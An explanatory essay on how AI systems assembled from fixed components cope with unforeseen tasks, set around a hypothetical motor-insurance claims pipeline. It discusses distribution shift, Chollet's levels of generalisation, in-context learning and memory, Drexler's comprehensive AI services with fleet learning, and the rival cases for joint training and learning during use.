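# How well AI systems built from fixed components generalise to tasks their designers did not anticipate

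## What fixed components and unforeseen tasks are

Engineers build many AI systems out of separate parts. For example, one part turns speech into text, another looks things up in a database, and a third drafts a reply. Each part has usually stopped learning before the system goes into service. Engineers can test a part that stays the same and replace it without rebuilding the rest of the system. It is less clear how such systems cope with tasks that nobody had in mind when building them. Researchers also disagree about what should happen after release. Some would keep the parts fixed and do any further learning elsewhere, some would train all the parts together as one system, and some would let the system keep learning while people use it. A compromise would allow later learning only on known tasks, but that limit might reduce the system's *robustness*, its ability to keep performing acceptably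 when conditions change.

### Training, use and components

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function containing adjustable numbers, called *parameters* or weights. A large language model has billions of them. In training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters step by step to bring the model's outputs closer to the desired ones. In use, or deployment, the model computes outputs for the inputs it receives. The parameters could keep changing during deployment, but usually they do not. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this the "train-then-fix" paradigm and find that many famous systems follow it, including AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. They want more systems to learn after release, but grant that some have no need to, such as a checkers program that has provably solved the game.

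A *component*, or module, is a part of an AI system with its own function and a defined input and output. The specification of what goes in and what comes out is its *interface*. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, writes a modular system as

$$f(x) = g(r(x))$$

where $x$ is the input, $r$ is a routing function that selects which components to run, and $g$ combines their outputs. In a larger system a *coordinator* does the routing: it decides which components handle a task, in what order and with what inputs. As long as the interfaces hold, engineers can swap in an upgraded component, add one, or carry one over to another system.

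A *fixed component* is one whose parameters do not change while the system is in use. It can still be replaced between versions, at intervals that vary widely. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) puts the update cycle of deployed language models at weeks to months. Behdin and colleagues describe a code-completion tool, Cursor Tab, whose makers take one and a half to two hours to release a model and gather the data for the next update.

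One reason to fix a component is that earlier testing then still applies to it. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that a released model file collects benchmark reports, adversarial reviews, integration tests and, increasingly, an outside body's approval, and that all of these refer to one exact set of weights. If the weights change, the approval is for a different model.

### A claims system and three kinds of novelty

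An insurer in England might handle motor claims with five fixed components. A speech transcriber turns phone calls into text, a translator puts foreign-language text into English, and a form reader extracts names, dates and amounts from scanned forms. A rule checker compares the claim with the policy and the law and works out a payment. A letter writer drafts the reply. A coordinator passes each claim through the components that claim needs.

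Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a system of this type that the company has used in Australia since July 2025. Its seven specialised AI agents handle claims for food that spoiled in a power cut. A planner starts the work, other agents check the cover, the weather records and signs of fraud, and a person makes the payment decision. Allianz deliberately kept the task narrow, with a limit of A$500 per claim, and is now considering travel delays and simple car claims.

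The mildest novelty for the imaginary system is a changed input for a known task. For example, a caller might report a collision in an accent that is rare in the transcriber's training recordings. Every component still performs its usual task, and the only uncertainty is whether the transcriber will transcribe the call accurately enough.

A new combination of known components is harder. Suppose the designers tested the rule checker on typed forms and the translator on letters, and a customer now phones in a claim in Polish. The coordinator can chain the transcriber, translator and rule checker, because each produces text and the next accepts text, but nobody has tested that chain. Callers correct themselves mid-sentence, and if the translator drops a "not", the rule checker receives a false statement that looks ordinary. The interface guarantees that the format fits, but not that the content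 resembles the component's training data. *Compositional generalisation* is success on new combinations of elements that each appeared in training. It depends partly on *coverage*, which is the range of components and combinations that the training data include.

Then a claimant encloses a hand-drawn sketch of the junction, and the payment depends on who had right of way. The system lacks a component that this task needs. The form reader may pick out the street names, but no ordering of the five components can determine fault from the drawing.

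*Building Generalization Into Behavior Generation Via Adaptive Compositions of Regularities* (Battaje, Bernhard and colleagues, 2026) shows the same limit in a problem small enough to analyse completely. A simulated robot had to keep a set distance from a target, using vision and a measurement of its own velocity. The researchers built in four physical relationships, one being that near objects shift across the field of view faster than distant ones, and let sensor readings determine how much each relationship counted at any moment. They then tested the robot in 17 scenarios with moving targets, obstacles, disturbances and altered sensors, without redesigning or retraining it. It behaved appropriately in 16. It failed when it had to steer by acceleration without any measurement of velocity, a case in which the four relationships provably do not contain enough information. However, the researchers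 had chosen a problem for which they could list every relevant relationship, and no insurer can do that for its claims.

Whether a component is missing also depends on how broad the existing ones are. If the insurer replaces its form reader with a general-purpose model that accepts any image, the system can take the sketch as input, although the sketch is still unusual for that model. Systems built from broad models lack a needed component less often, so generalisation depends more on how well a single component handles inputs far from its usual ones.

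### Changed inputs and changed answers

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data in a system's training and the data it meets in use. Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for the correct output. Then $p(x)$ describes how often each input occurs, and $p(y \mid x)$ describes which answers are correct for a given input, and with what probability. Together they determine how often each pair of input and answer turns up:

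$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines *covariate shift* as a change in the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, while the distribution of correct answers for a given input, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. In *concept shift*, $p(y \mid x)$ changes and $p(x)$ stays the same.

The unfamiliar accent is a covariate shift. The insurer gets more calls of a type that used to be rare, but the correct transcript of any given call has not changed. The shift can still cause errors, because a trained model only approximates $p(y \mid x)$, and the approximation tends to be poor where training examples were scarce.

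English law sets a fixed tariff of compensation for whiplash, the neck injury common in car accidents, and a recent change to that tariff is an example of concept shift. *The whiplash tariff and guidance on minor psychological injuries*, a UK government page, gives £240 for an injury of up to three months if the accident happened between 31 May 2021 and 30 May 2025, and £275 if it happened later. Official Injury Claim's *Revised whiplash tariff now approved* (2025), a notice from the official claims portal, told claimants that the claims process would not change. The same form describing the same injury now has a different right answer, and a rule checker that still uses the old figures will set compensation too low.

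Of the two, the insurer is more likely to overlook the tariff change. A monitor that watches incoming claims can detect strange audio, but after the tariff change the forms look exactly as before. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) explains that detecting concept shift requires labelled data, meaning new cases with their correct answers. The insurer could use new claims that a human adjuster has already settled. Someone who reads the regulations could also notice the change.

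The classification depends on what the rule checker receives. If its interface carries only the duration of the injury, £240 and £275 are both correct for the same input, because claims for earlier accidents continue at the old rate alongside the new ones. Retraining cannot fix this, so the insurer has to add the accident date to the interface. Once the date is part of $x$, the correct answer for every old date is unchanged, and the problem is now that the training data contain no accidents after 30 May 2025.

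The textbook definitions are hard to apply at that point, because an input that never occurred has no old $p(y \mid x)$ to compare with. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) gets round this by matching old and new inputs with optimal transport, a method for pairing two distributions at the lowest total distance, and comparing the answers within each pair. That works well enough for accident dates a few weeks apart. The calculation would also return a number for the junction sketch, but the number would be hard to interpret when the nearest old input is a typed form.

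### New to the system or new to its developers

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of generalisation, and the difference matters a good deal for systems that people assemble by hand. *System-centric generalisation* is the ability to handle situations that are new to the learning system itself, such as images outside its training set. *Developer-aware generalisation* is the ability to handle situations that are new to both the system and its developer.

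Suppose the insurer's developers read about electric scooters and write a rule for them before any scooter claim comes in. When the first one arrives, the system settles it correctly without having processed an example. This is generalisation by the system-centric measure but not by the developer-aware measure, because the developers anticipated the claim. Much of the competence of a system built from fixed components comes from such decisions by its developers, including which components to include, what their interfaces carry and how the coordinator routes tasks. A *foreseen task* is therefore one that the designers had in mind and trained or tested the system for, and an *unforeseen task* is one that neither the system nor its designers had met before it arose in use. Chollet criticised the multi-task benchmarks of the time because developers knew all the tasks in advance and could prepare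 for them. He proposed the ARC puzzles as a test of abilities that such preparation would not supply.

Chollet also ranked generalisation by degree:

- *Absence of generalisation*: nothing is uncertain, as with a program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every position.
- *Local generalisation*, or robustness: the system handles new examples from a known distribution, for a known task or a well-defined set of them, after dense sampling in training. Chollet's phrase is adaptation to "known unknowns".
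- *Broad generalisation*, or flexibility: the system handles a wide category of related tasks without further human help, including situations its creators could not have foreseen.
- *Extreme generalisation*: the system handles entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

Understanding a familiar accent in a new voice requires local generalisation. An accent absent from the recordings fits that definition less well, and judging sketches along with whatever else claimants may enclose requires broad generalisation. Chollet thought that arguably no AI system had reached the broad level, but he wrote that seven years ago, before today's language-model agents existed.

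Those agents also complicate the test because nobody has read the whole training corpus of a large language model, so a task that is new to the developers may already be in the model's training data. *GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2026) addresses this with business rules that are internal conventions of particular companies and absent from the models' general knowledge. The benchmark spreads the rules of one business across five training tasks and recombines them in five test tasks, so a test task may require a priority rule and a blacklist rule that no training task contained together. Across 240 tasks, learning from the training half raised accuracy on the test half by up to 16.44 percentage points, but the best agents still scored far below the 91.6% achieved by an agent with full knowledge of the rules. The size of the gain should be read with some caution, because the benchmark includes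 only groups of tasks on which a trial agent improved by roughly 10 to 30 points after training.

### Where learning can be stored

In that experiment the agents learned without changing their parameters, by writing what they learned into "skills", reusable instructions that they carried into the test tasks. Zhou and colleagues express an agent's behaviour as $P(y \mid C, \theta)$, the probability of an output $y$ given the parameters $\theta$ and everything else that conditions the model, $C$. Learning can change $\theta$ or $C$. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides the system more finely, into the model, its prompt and memory, its tools, and the architecture that connects them, any of which can change with experience. For the claims system it is enough to distinguish four places where learning can make changes: the parameters, the current context,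 an external memory and stored code.

The context is the text or other data that the model receives with a request. *In-context learning* means adapting to information in the context without changing any parameters. If the insurer includes three corrected letters in the letter writer's context, the next letter will probably follow their style. The effect ends when the context no longer includes those examples.

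Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed how closely this can resemble a change of parameters. A transformer, the usual design of a language model, contains attention layers, which mix information from the context into each position, followed by ordinary layers that multiply the result by a weight matrix $W$. Let $a$ be the attention layer's output for a query on its own, and $a + \delta$ its output when the context is present. Now define

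$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^{2}}$$

Because $a^{\top}a = \lVert a \rVert^{2}$, $(W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa + W\delta = W(a + \delta)$. The old weights with the context therefore produce exactly what the altered weights would have produced without it. The computer never carries out this update, which differs from query to query. The identity shows that a model with fixed parameters can behave as if its parameters had changed. It holds for any context, useful or not, so it does not show that the model learns anything worthwhile.

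*Panini* (2026) notes that in-context learning alone doesn't settle what to keep for next time. An external memory fills that gap. The claims system might save each correction an adjuster makes and retrieve the relevant ones when a similar claim arrives. *Panini* favours such records because people can verify, update or remove them one at a time, which is difficult with knowledge spread across parameters. Finally, the system can store what it learns as code. An agent can write a small program that looks up the tariff by accident date and call it from then on, or engineers can let the agent rewrite the coordinator's instructions.

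*Continual learning* is learning from a stream of new data or tasks while keeping earlier abilities. It carries a constant risk of *interference*, a change in behaviour on one task caused by learning another. Harmful interference is called forgetting. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) broadens continual learning to mean growing competence as the world changes, which includes both new kinds of work and old work whose facts have changed, like the tariff. Its experiments suggest that a system can forget even when its parameters stay fixed. The researchers took an eight-billion-parameter language model through tool use, then financial questions, then biology. A method that only rewrote the model's prompt gained almost 40% on the financial questions but lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. Only one method ended at or above its starting level on all three,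 and it updated the parameters while pulling the model towards its own earlier outputs. The experiments used one small model and one order of tasks, so the methods may rank differently in other settings.

For the insurer, a promise that components stay fixed is incomplete unless it specifies which parts of the system it covers. All five sets of parameters can match the approved files exactly while a growing memory of past corrections changes what the system pays. Anyone who wants to separate learning from competence, as the engineer Eric Drexler proposes, has to decide which of the two that memory belongs to.

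## The case for fixed components with learning kept separate

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the fullest argument for keeping components fixed. Drexler expected advanced AI to arrive as a growing collection of services, and he argued against the picture then common in AI safety research, of one powerful agent that learns, acts and modifies itself in pursuit of its own goals. A service performs a task, such as translating a letter or designing a neural network, for a person or another program. Some services would develop new ones, and the collection could in time cover practically any task that people want done. Drexler calls this *comprehensive AI services*, or CAIS. He was partly describing how companies already built AI and partly advising them to continue that way, because he thought ordinary engineering methods would make powerful AI easier to control.

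### Learning and competence

People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. Drexler thinks the word covers two abilities, learning and competence, that can exist separately. He imagines a drug that leaves a brilliant scientist unable to form long-term memories. The scientist can still solve hard problems, and most people would still call that intelligence.

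Keeping learning separate from use is standard practice in AI development. Drexler's example is reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program scores a system's actions and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely. The scores, called rewards, are used only during training. The trained system plays its game or steers its robot without them. Developers can therefore release each version as fixed, stable software, whatever technology is inside it. A new copy gets all of its competence from a download, whereas each new human expert needs years of teaching. Learning can also draw on the experience of many copies at once, and developers can switch learning off.

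Drexler is interested in this separation mainly because of control. A system that learns whenever it acts may change its behaviour at any time, and people who assume that intelligence always works this way will overlook the option of a system that stays as it was when they tested it. Drexler's workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), list the separation of learning and performance among the features that help with safety. Drexler's *Why intelligence isn’t a thing* adds that developers who train first and deploy later can control what the system learns by filtering the data.

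The argument shows that a fixed system can be competent, but not how well it copes with an unforeseen task. The scientist's case illustrates the difficulty. With working memory intact, the scientist could study an unfamiliar problem all afternoon and perhaps solve it, much as a language model adapts to what is in its context. But the scientist would have to start again the next morning.

A store of past corrections, like the one in the insurer's claims system, would prevent that kind of amnesia without changing any parameters. Drexler's scheme seems to treat such a store as part of learning. One control he lists for developers is restarting a system from a saved state, which limits what it retains. The insurer could clear the memory after each claim, or test additions to it before the system uses them, as it would test a new software version.

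### Reusing tested components

Drexler expects advanced systems to have many distinct parts because engineers develop them by combining existing systems. For example, a self-driving car that converses with its passengers needs vision, route planning, speech recognition and a way to interpret what the passengers want, and engineers already have separate systems for these jobs. Drexler thinks it is a mistake to start from an imaginary all-purpose system and ask how to divide it up, since nobody has to build the undivided system first.

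With this structure, engineers can test each component on its own in several settings, then test the assembled system. They can also reuse a stable component in a product with a different purpose. The insurer's speech transcriber, for example, could go into a system for household claims, along with its test results. Those results show how it performed on the recordings the engineers used, but show little about how the household system's other parts will handle its mistakes. Drexler asks for tests of the whole system as well as its components, but an unforeseen task may need a combination that neither set of tests included.

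The main alternative is *end-to-end training*, which adjusts all parts of a system together to improve the final output. Drexler granted that it had produced startling advances in games and robot movement, but he doubted that it would extend to a system that both drives and holds witty conversations, because it was hard to say what single set of inputs and objectives would train such a system well. He also pointed out that Teh and colleagues had trouble in 2017 transferring learning between quite similar video games. Critics had already told him that separate components might be expensive to develop, and the AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah questioned whether separate services would keep pace with more unified systems.

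Drexler's best example of a component that helps with unforeseen events is a model that predicts when children will chase balls into the road. This rarely happens in front of any particular car, so a model that learns only from driving may never learn to predict it. Children often chase balls on playgrounds, however, so a separate model of human behaviour, trained in many settings, could supply the prediction that a child may follow a ball that rolls out between parked cars. Drexler regards this use of one component in many contexts as a powerful form of transfer learning, which uses knowledge from one task to improve performance on another.

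For this to work in a real car, three things have to go right within about a second. The vision component has to report a ball, since "small moving object" would be too vague for the model of people to predict a child from. The coordinator has to consult that model while no person is in view. And what the model learned about playgrounds has to hold near traffic, where some children will have learned to stop at the kerb. Drexler offers the case as an illustration and reports no experiment. It is a good argument for training on data from outside the task, but a single large model trained on both roads and playgrounds might learn the same thing. In 2019 Drexler had reason to think such a model impractical.

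### Matching tasks to services

A system with thousands of components needs a way to find the right one for a task that nobody has assigned to a component in advance. Drexler proposes using *embeddings*, the lists of numbers with which neural networks represent things. A good embedding gives similar things similar numbers, so two photographs of dogs become neighbouring points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Researchers had already put different kinds of things into one space, such as recipes and pictures of the finished dishes, so that a picture could be used to find its recipe. Drexler suggests doing the same with tasks and services, so that a task's embedding could be used to find a suitable service. The embedding would capture whether the task involves vision, planning or language, what it is about, what output it needs, and conditions such as speed or safety.

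The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*. For a task vector $t$ and a service vector $s$ it is

$$\cos(t,s)=\frac{t\cdot s}{\lVert t\rVert\,\lVert s\rVert}$$

where $t\cdot s$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and $\lVert t\rVert$ is the length of $t$. The value is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random vectors in a space of $d$ dimensions typically have a similarity within about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of zero, or roughly 0.03 for a thousand dimensions. In such a space even a similarity of 0.3 is very unlikely to be chance.

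A toy version of the claims system needs only four dimensions. Score each task and service for how much it involves speech, written text, rules and sums, and spatial layout, in that order. The transcriber is $(3,1,0,0)$, the form reader $(0,3,0,1)$ and the rule checker $(0,1,3,0)$. Now a garage leaves a voicemail with a repair estimate, a task the designers never considered, which scores $(3,1,1,0)$. Its similarity to the transcriber is

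$$\frac{3\cdot 3+1\cdot 1}{\sqrt{11}\,\sqrt{10}}\approx 0.95$$

The hand-drawn junction sketch scores $(0,1,1,4)$. The similarities are:

| Service | Garage voicemail | Junction sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Transcriber | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Form reader | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Rule checker | 0.38 | 0.30 |

If the designers let a service take any task with a similarity of at least 0.8, each service covers a region of the space, which Drexler calls a tile. The voicemail lies on the transcriber's tile, so it goes to the transcriber. The sketch lies in a gap between tiles. A coordinator without a cut-off would still send it to the nearest service, the form reader, which would return the street names.

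Broader services have larger tiles, but many small tiles can cover as much of the space as a few large ones. Drexler concludes that developers can worry less about making each model general if the matching works well. He had evidence that the search is fast, since one algorithm could find 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds on a single processor. The retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products, but that is an easier problem because a poor suggestion does little harm and the retailer can tell from customers' clicks which suggestions were good. Drexler is more confident of tiles as a way to think about broad ability than as a design, and says the picture would remain useful even if some other matching technique turned out better.

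A task that falls in a gap goes to a slower service that builds what is missing. The first backstop is *metalearning*, which uses a system trained to learn new tasks from limited data. For the insurer, a metalearning service might produce a sketch reader from a few hundred old sketches and the adjusters' decisions on fault. In case that fails, Drexler imagines a deeper backstop of AI research services that search through network designs, training methods and datasets. These services are very large tiles, and their first use takes a lot of time, data and computing. Once the sketch reader exists, later sketches go straight to it.

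So Drexler's system gets its generality from developing new components, and the existing ones can stay as they are. Even the metalearning service need not change, because it can build a new capability without modifying itself. The drawback is delay, since the first claimant to submit a sketch has to wait for the new component or for a human adjuster. That is tolerable in insurance, but a car can't wait while a research service works out how children behave near balls.

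The scheme also depends on noticing the gap, and a component can match a task closely but still get it wrong. For example, a claim for a short whiplash injury from an accident in June 2025 scores $(0,1,3,0)$, the same as the rule checker, so their similarity is 1. But a rule checker that still has the old tariff will set the payment £35 too low. None of the four dimensions records the date, and adding one would help only if the designers knew that dates mattered. This error is worse than a gap in one respect, because a gap at least starts the search for a new component.

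Drexler limits his claim that distances will predict performance to "optimized embeddings". Developers could record how well each service did on each task and train the vectors so that services are close to the tasks they did well. That should make the matching fairly reliable for tasks like those in the records. An unforeseen task has no record, so the embedding has to generalise to it, as any other trained component would.

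### Pooling experience from many copies

A component that stays fixed in use can still contribute to learning. In Drexler's scheme, deployed copies collect experience, and a central development process combines it, trains and tests a new version, and sends that version to every copy. He based the scheme on self-driving cars. Tesla was then building about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware, and Drexler argued that a car learning only from its own journeys could never match cars that learned from the whole fleet.

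If a skill takes $T$ hours of experience to learn, $N$ copies together gather that experience in $T/N$ hours, and a training cost of $C$ comes to $C/N$ per copy. The work of giving human help is also divided among the copies. An owner might find it intolerable to advise a car on every new situation, but the burden is small if each situation needs advice only once for the whole fleet.

Drexler then applies the idea to errors. Suppose every copy has the same fault, which causes an error only in some rare situation. One copy meets the situation and makes the error, and the developers correct the fault in all the copies before another one meets it. Only one copy out of $N$ has then made the error. If each copy was equally likely to be the first, the chance that any given copy makes the error is at most $1/N$, or 0.001% for a fleet of 100,000 cars.

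The bound applies to each copy and each fault. The fleet still makes every such error once, and that first error could kill someone. If there are $K$ different faults, each copy makes about $K/N$ errors on average, so even a large fleet is safe only if the rare situations do not outnumber the copies.

Most of the weight rests on Drexler's condition that developers correct the cause "promptly". Suppose each copy meets the situation at random, at an average rate $\lambda$, and the correction reaches all copies a time $d$ after the first error. The chance that a given copy makes the error at least once is then

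$$\frac{1}{N}+\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\left(1-e^{-\lambda d}\right)\approx\frac{1}{N}+\lambda d$$

with the approximation holding when $\lambda d$ is small and $N$ is large. The first term is the chance of being the first copy to meet the situation, and the rest is the chance of meeting it while the correction is still on its way. If each of 100,000 cars meets the situation about once in ten years and the correction takes five weeks, $\lambda d$ is about 1%. Nearly a thousand cars will make the error, and enlarging the fleet does nothing to reduce that 1%. With a two-hour cycle like Cursor Tab's, only two or three more cars would make the error after the first one.

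The calculation still assumes that somebody notices the error. A car that hits a bollard leaves evidence, but a claimant who receives £35 too little may never find out. It also assumes that the developers can trace the cause and correct it without breaking something else, and that the copies do similar enough work for a correction prompted by one copy's error to help the others.

The copies also have to encounter the situation at different times. The new whiplash tariff took effect for every insurer in England on the same day, so a thousand copies of an outdated rule checker would have started underpaying at about the same time, and none could have warned the rest. Similarly, an attacker who discovers how to trick one copy can immediately try the trick on the others, and it will probably work because the copies are identical.

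### What Drexler changed after large language models

Drexler's report came out a month before OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. He reviewed his report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and found that the technology had developed very differently than he had expected. He had pictured specialised systems providing specialised services, but now one general model could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code.

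Drexler's largest concession was about the complexity of general systems. In 2019 he had argued that putting every ability into a single agent would make it needlessly hard to build. He later accepted that language models, which have broad abilities in one system, undercut this argument significantly, though not decisively. He also thought that general agents might be easier to develop than he had supposed, and that people would probably build them even though services had made them less valuable.

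Other parts of the argument held up better. Drexler thought GPT-4 strengthened the distinction between learning and competence. It learned from text before anyone used it, so a system can evidently learn a great deal without acting in the world. He also noted that developers still adapt general models to particular jobs, through further training or instructions in the prompt, so general ability makes specialised services easier to create. He described the tiling scheme as rather flat, since any task may go to any service, and thought that a later proposal of his, with more stable patterns of delegation, was closer to what developers were building.

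The concession weakens the case for dividing a system into many specialists more than the case for fixed components, because developers can fix a broad component as easily as a narrow one. A language model is trained on text about children, balls and roads, so it may already contain the knowledge that Drexler wanted a separate model of people to provide. In the tiling picture, a language model is an enormous tile with unclear edges, which makes it harder to tell when a task has fallen into a gap.

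Drexler (2025), in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, made a new case for specialists based on the computation needed for training. The computation needed to train a language model grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. Developers get the best results when they increase the two together, so the computation rises roughly with the square of the model's size. The computation used to train one model of 500 billion parameters could therefore train 100 models of 50 billion, with ten times as many parameters in total, or 10,000 models of 5 billion, with a hundred times as many.

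Those totals overstate the gain in knowledge if every small model has to learn the same grammar and common sense before it can specialise. Drexler also acknowledges that specialists take work to develop and coordinate. Someone has to decide where a specialist is worthwhile, gather its training data and judge its output. The people who can do this for cardiology, for example, work in hospitals and seldom know how to train models. He says that enlarging general models had been easier for these reasons, and had worked unexpectedly well. He expects AI assistance to reduce both kinds of work.

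In this newer version, a large general model specialises in coordination. It interprets the request, keeps track of the context and delegates to smaller models or tools. Drexler's example is Biomni, a biomedical system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. He warns that new combinations of components can also create new risks, and that a coordinator with few abilities of its own could still control enormous resources.

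Drexler believes events since 2019 support his view. Drexler (2026), in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, writes that systems of several components have become dominant and that coordination is now central. Jack Clark (2026), in his newsletter *Import AI 441*, praises him for seeing before ChatGPT that powerful AI would first appear as a set of interacting services. The evidence that such systems are dominant is weaker than Drexler's claim suggests. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* relies on a 2024 statement by Berkeley researchers that leading results increasingly came from such systems, and the industry figures in *Orchestrating Intelligence* come from an AI-generated summary that Drexler says he did not check and asks readers not to cite. Neither source compares a system of specialists with a single general model on tasks new to both.

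Drexler's position on learning has hardly changed. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* again recommends training first and deploying afterwards, and describes a frozen model as stable because it performs without modifying itself. Drexler adds that developers can keep to this pattern "wherever it is useful", which is weaker than saying they always should. In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler (2026) accepts that systems that build up skills and carry their understanding from one context to the next will be useful for more complex work. He still prefers to spread new learning through shared updates based on the pooled experience of all the copies.

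He now thinks those updates could come more often. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* he expects the update cycle for a specialised model to shrink from months to days, and eventually to hours where risks are low and developers have good measures of performance. Faster updates would reduce the $\lambda d$ term and bring the error rate closer to his $1/N$. But they would also leave less time to test each version before release, and one of his main reasons for fixing components was that developers could test a version that would then stay the same.

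## The cases for joint training and for learning during use

Drexler's critics object to two separate features of his scheme. Some doubt that engineers can choose good boundaries between components, and would train the whole system jointly so that training determines how the work is divided. Others object to fixing the components at release, because they think a system that stops learning will become outdated as conditions change. One can accept either objection without the other. For example, a large language model is a single jointly trained system, but its developers usually fix its parameters before release.

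### Tasks that do not split cleanly

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, argued that many complex tasks do not divide easily into subtasks. His example was the essay he was writing, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind. That impression came from conversations and reading, drew on a lot of background knowledge and kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how several services would share the work of understanding an idea, or how a single service that did all the understanding would work with a separate one that wrote the essay.

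The insurer has a milder version of this problem. Suppose a caller says "I'd stopped" after a long pause. The transcriber leaves out the pause, so the rule checker receives only a plain statement that the car had stopped. A human adjuster would have heard the pause and asked about it. The designers could add pauses to the interface, but they would first have to realise that pauses matter.

Ngo accepts the use of modules but objects to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each module does and how it communicates with the others. He thinks people do not understand the best cognitive structures well enough to design them, and that learned representations were already outperforming human-made ones on fairly simple tasks. Drexler cannot answer this objection by defining a service as any part that does useful computation. Ngo points out that each lobe of the human brain would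 then count as a service, so knowing that a system is made of services would tell us nothing about its safety.

A little notation shows what a learned interface gains and loses. Let the first component turn an input $x$ into a message $z$ using parameters $\theta_1$, and let the second turn $z$ into an answer $\hat{y}$ using parameters $\theta_2$. In separate training, engineers decide what $z$ should be, such as an accurate transcript, and train each component for its own job. In joint training they score only the final answer, with an error measure $L$, and the chain rule of calculus shows how to adjust the first component:

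$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_1}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{y}}\cdot\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial z}\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta_1}$$

The middle factor measures how the second component's answer depends on the message. If pauses help to predict the right payment, training will push the transcriber to include them in $z$, although nobody specified that it should. But training doesn't reward the transcriber for keeping information that made no difference to payments in the training data. If a household claims team later reuses the transcriber, it may leave out details that team needs, such as a leaking boiler.

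Ngo next argues from the fact that people use most of the same mental faculties for most of their tasks. If many services need similar faculties, it would be more efficient to build those faculties once, in one system, and more efficient still if that system could learn new tasks as fast as people do. Drexler's scheme includes fast learning, but as a separate service that builds a component for later use. Ngo has in mind a system that learns a task when the task first comes up, so the claimant with the junction sketch would not have to wait for a new component. He thinks such a system would no longer be a service and would bring back the safety problems that Drexler hoped to avoid.

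Ngo sums up his objections as a dilemma: powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified system. He also doubts that the component that combines them could stay narrow. The dilemma describes the trade-off well, but it does not rule out services that are both safe and powerful enough to combine, and translation may be one. As Drexler observes, Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and a translator with much more knowledge of the world could have the same narrow goal.

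Ngo expected AI services to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before a single system could do nearly everything. He thought deep learning might keep succeeding on tasks with plenty of data without learning to reason generally. For instance, a system could learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough for most cases without understanding law as a lawyer does. It would presumably do worst on cases unlike those it learned from, such as the first under a new statute.

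### Structured systems first, integrated systems later

In his 2019 summary of Drexler's report, Rohin Shah expected developers to build a structured system first for any particular task, because it needs less computing power, and to replace it gradually with an integrated one as data, computing power and model capacity grew. He thought this had already happened in computer vision and language processing and was starting to happen in robotics.

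There is a simple mathematical reason to expect it. Suppose engineers have trained two components separately and ended up with parameters $\theta_1^{s}$ and $\theta_2^{s}$. Joint training could start from those values and change them only where that reduces the final error. The lowest error it could reach is therefore no higher than before:

$$\min_{\theta_1,\theta_2} L(\theta_1,\theta_2)\;\le\; L(\theta_1^{s},\theta_2^{s})$$

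In practice, training may not find the minimum, and with little data it may find parameters that fit the examples but nothing else, so a structured system can do better early on. The inequality also compares errors on the training data. Two years later Shah still held his prediction, but he phrased it as a claim about the training distribution. An unforeseen task will often lie outside that distribution, so even if Shah is right about every task that developers train for, the structured system might still do better on the rest. Supporters of joint training can answer that a large enough model is trained on so much data that few tasks are completely outside its training.

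Shah also expected integrated systems to take over one task after another while people used structured systems to attempt harder ones. This makes recent history hard to interpret. Drexler cites the spread of systems with several components as support for his view, but Shah also predicted that such systems would be doing the most complex work at any given time. They disagree about whether integrated systems later take over that work. As Shah expected, general language models now do translation and summarising, which once had their own specialised systems. It is less clear whether a single model will replace the 150 tools of a system like Biomni.

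Drexler replied to Shah by email, and Shah posted parts of the reply. Drexler rejected the intuition that a unified agent would be more integrated, flexible or efficient than comparable services. He attributed it to an "illusion of simplicity", in which people picture the agent as one opaque box and forget the mechanism inside. An agent that drives and converses still needs mechanisms for vision, planning and speech. Shah agreed that the box hides its mechanism, but still expected integrated systems to win. Drexler's reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks that unity removes the complexity, but a weaker one to the case for joint training, where the training process builds the mechanism and engineers do not have to design it. Drexler's later concession about language models concerned this point.

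Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes the historical case for leaving such work to training. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he reviewed 70 years of AI research and found that general methods that make use of growing computing power had won by a large margin. In 1997 a chess program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. Go followed about 20 years later, with programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Vision researchers similarly replaced hand-designed features with networks that learn their own. Sutton argues that each time, built-in knowledge helped at first and satisfied the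 researchers, but progress then levelled off and a method that used more computation overtook the hand-built one.

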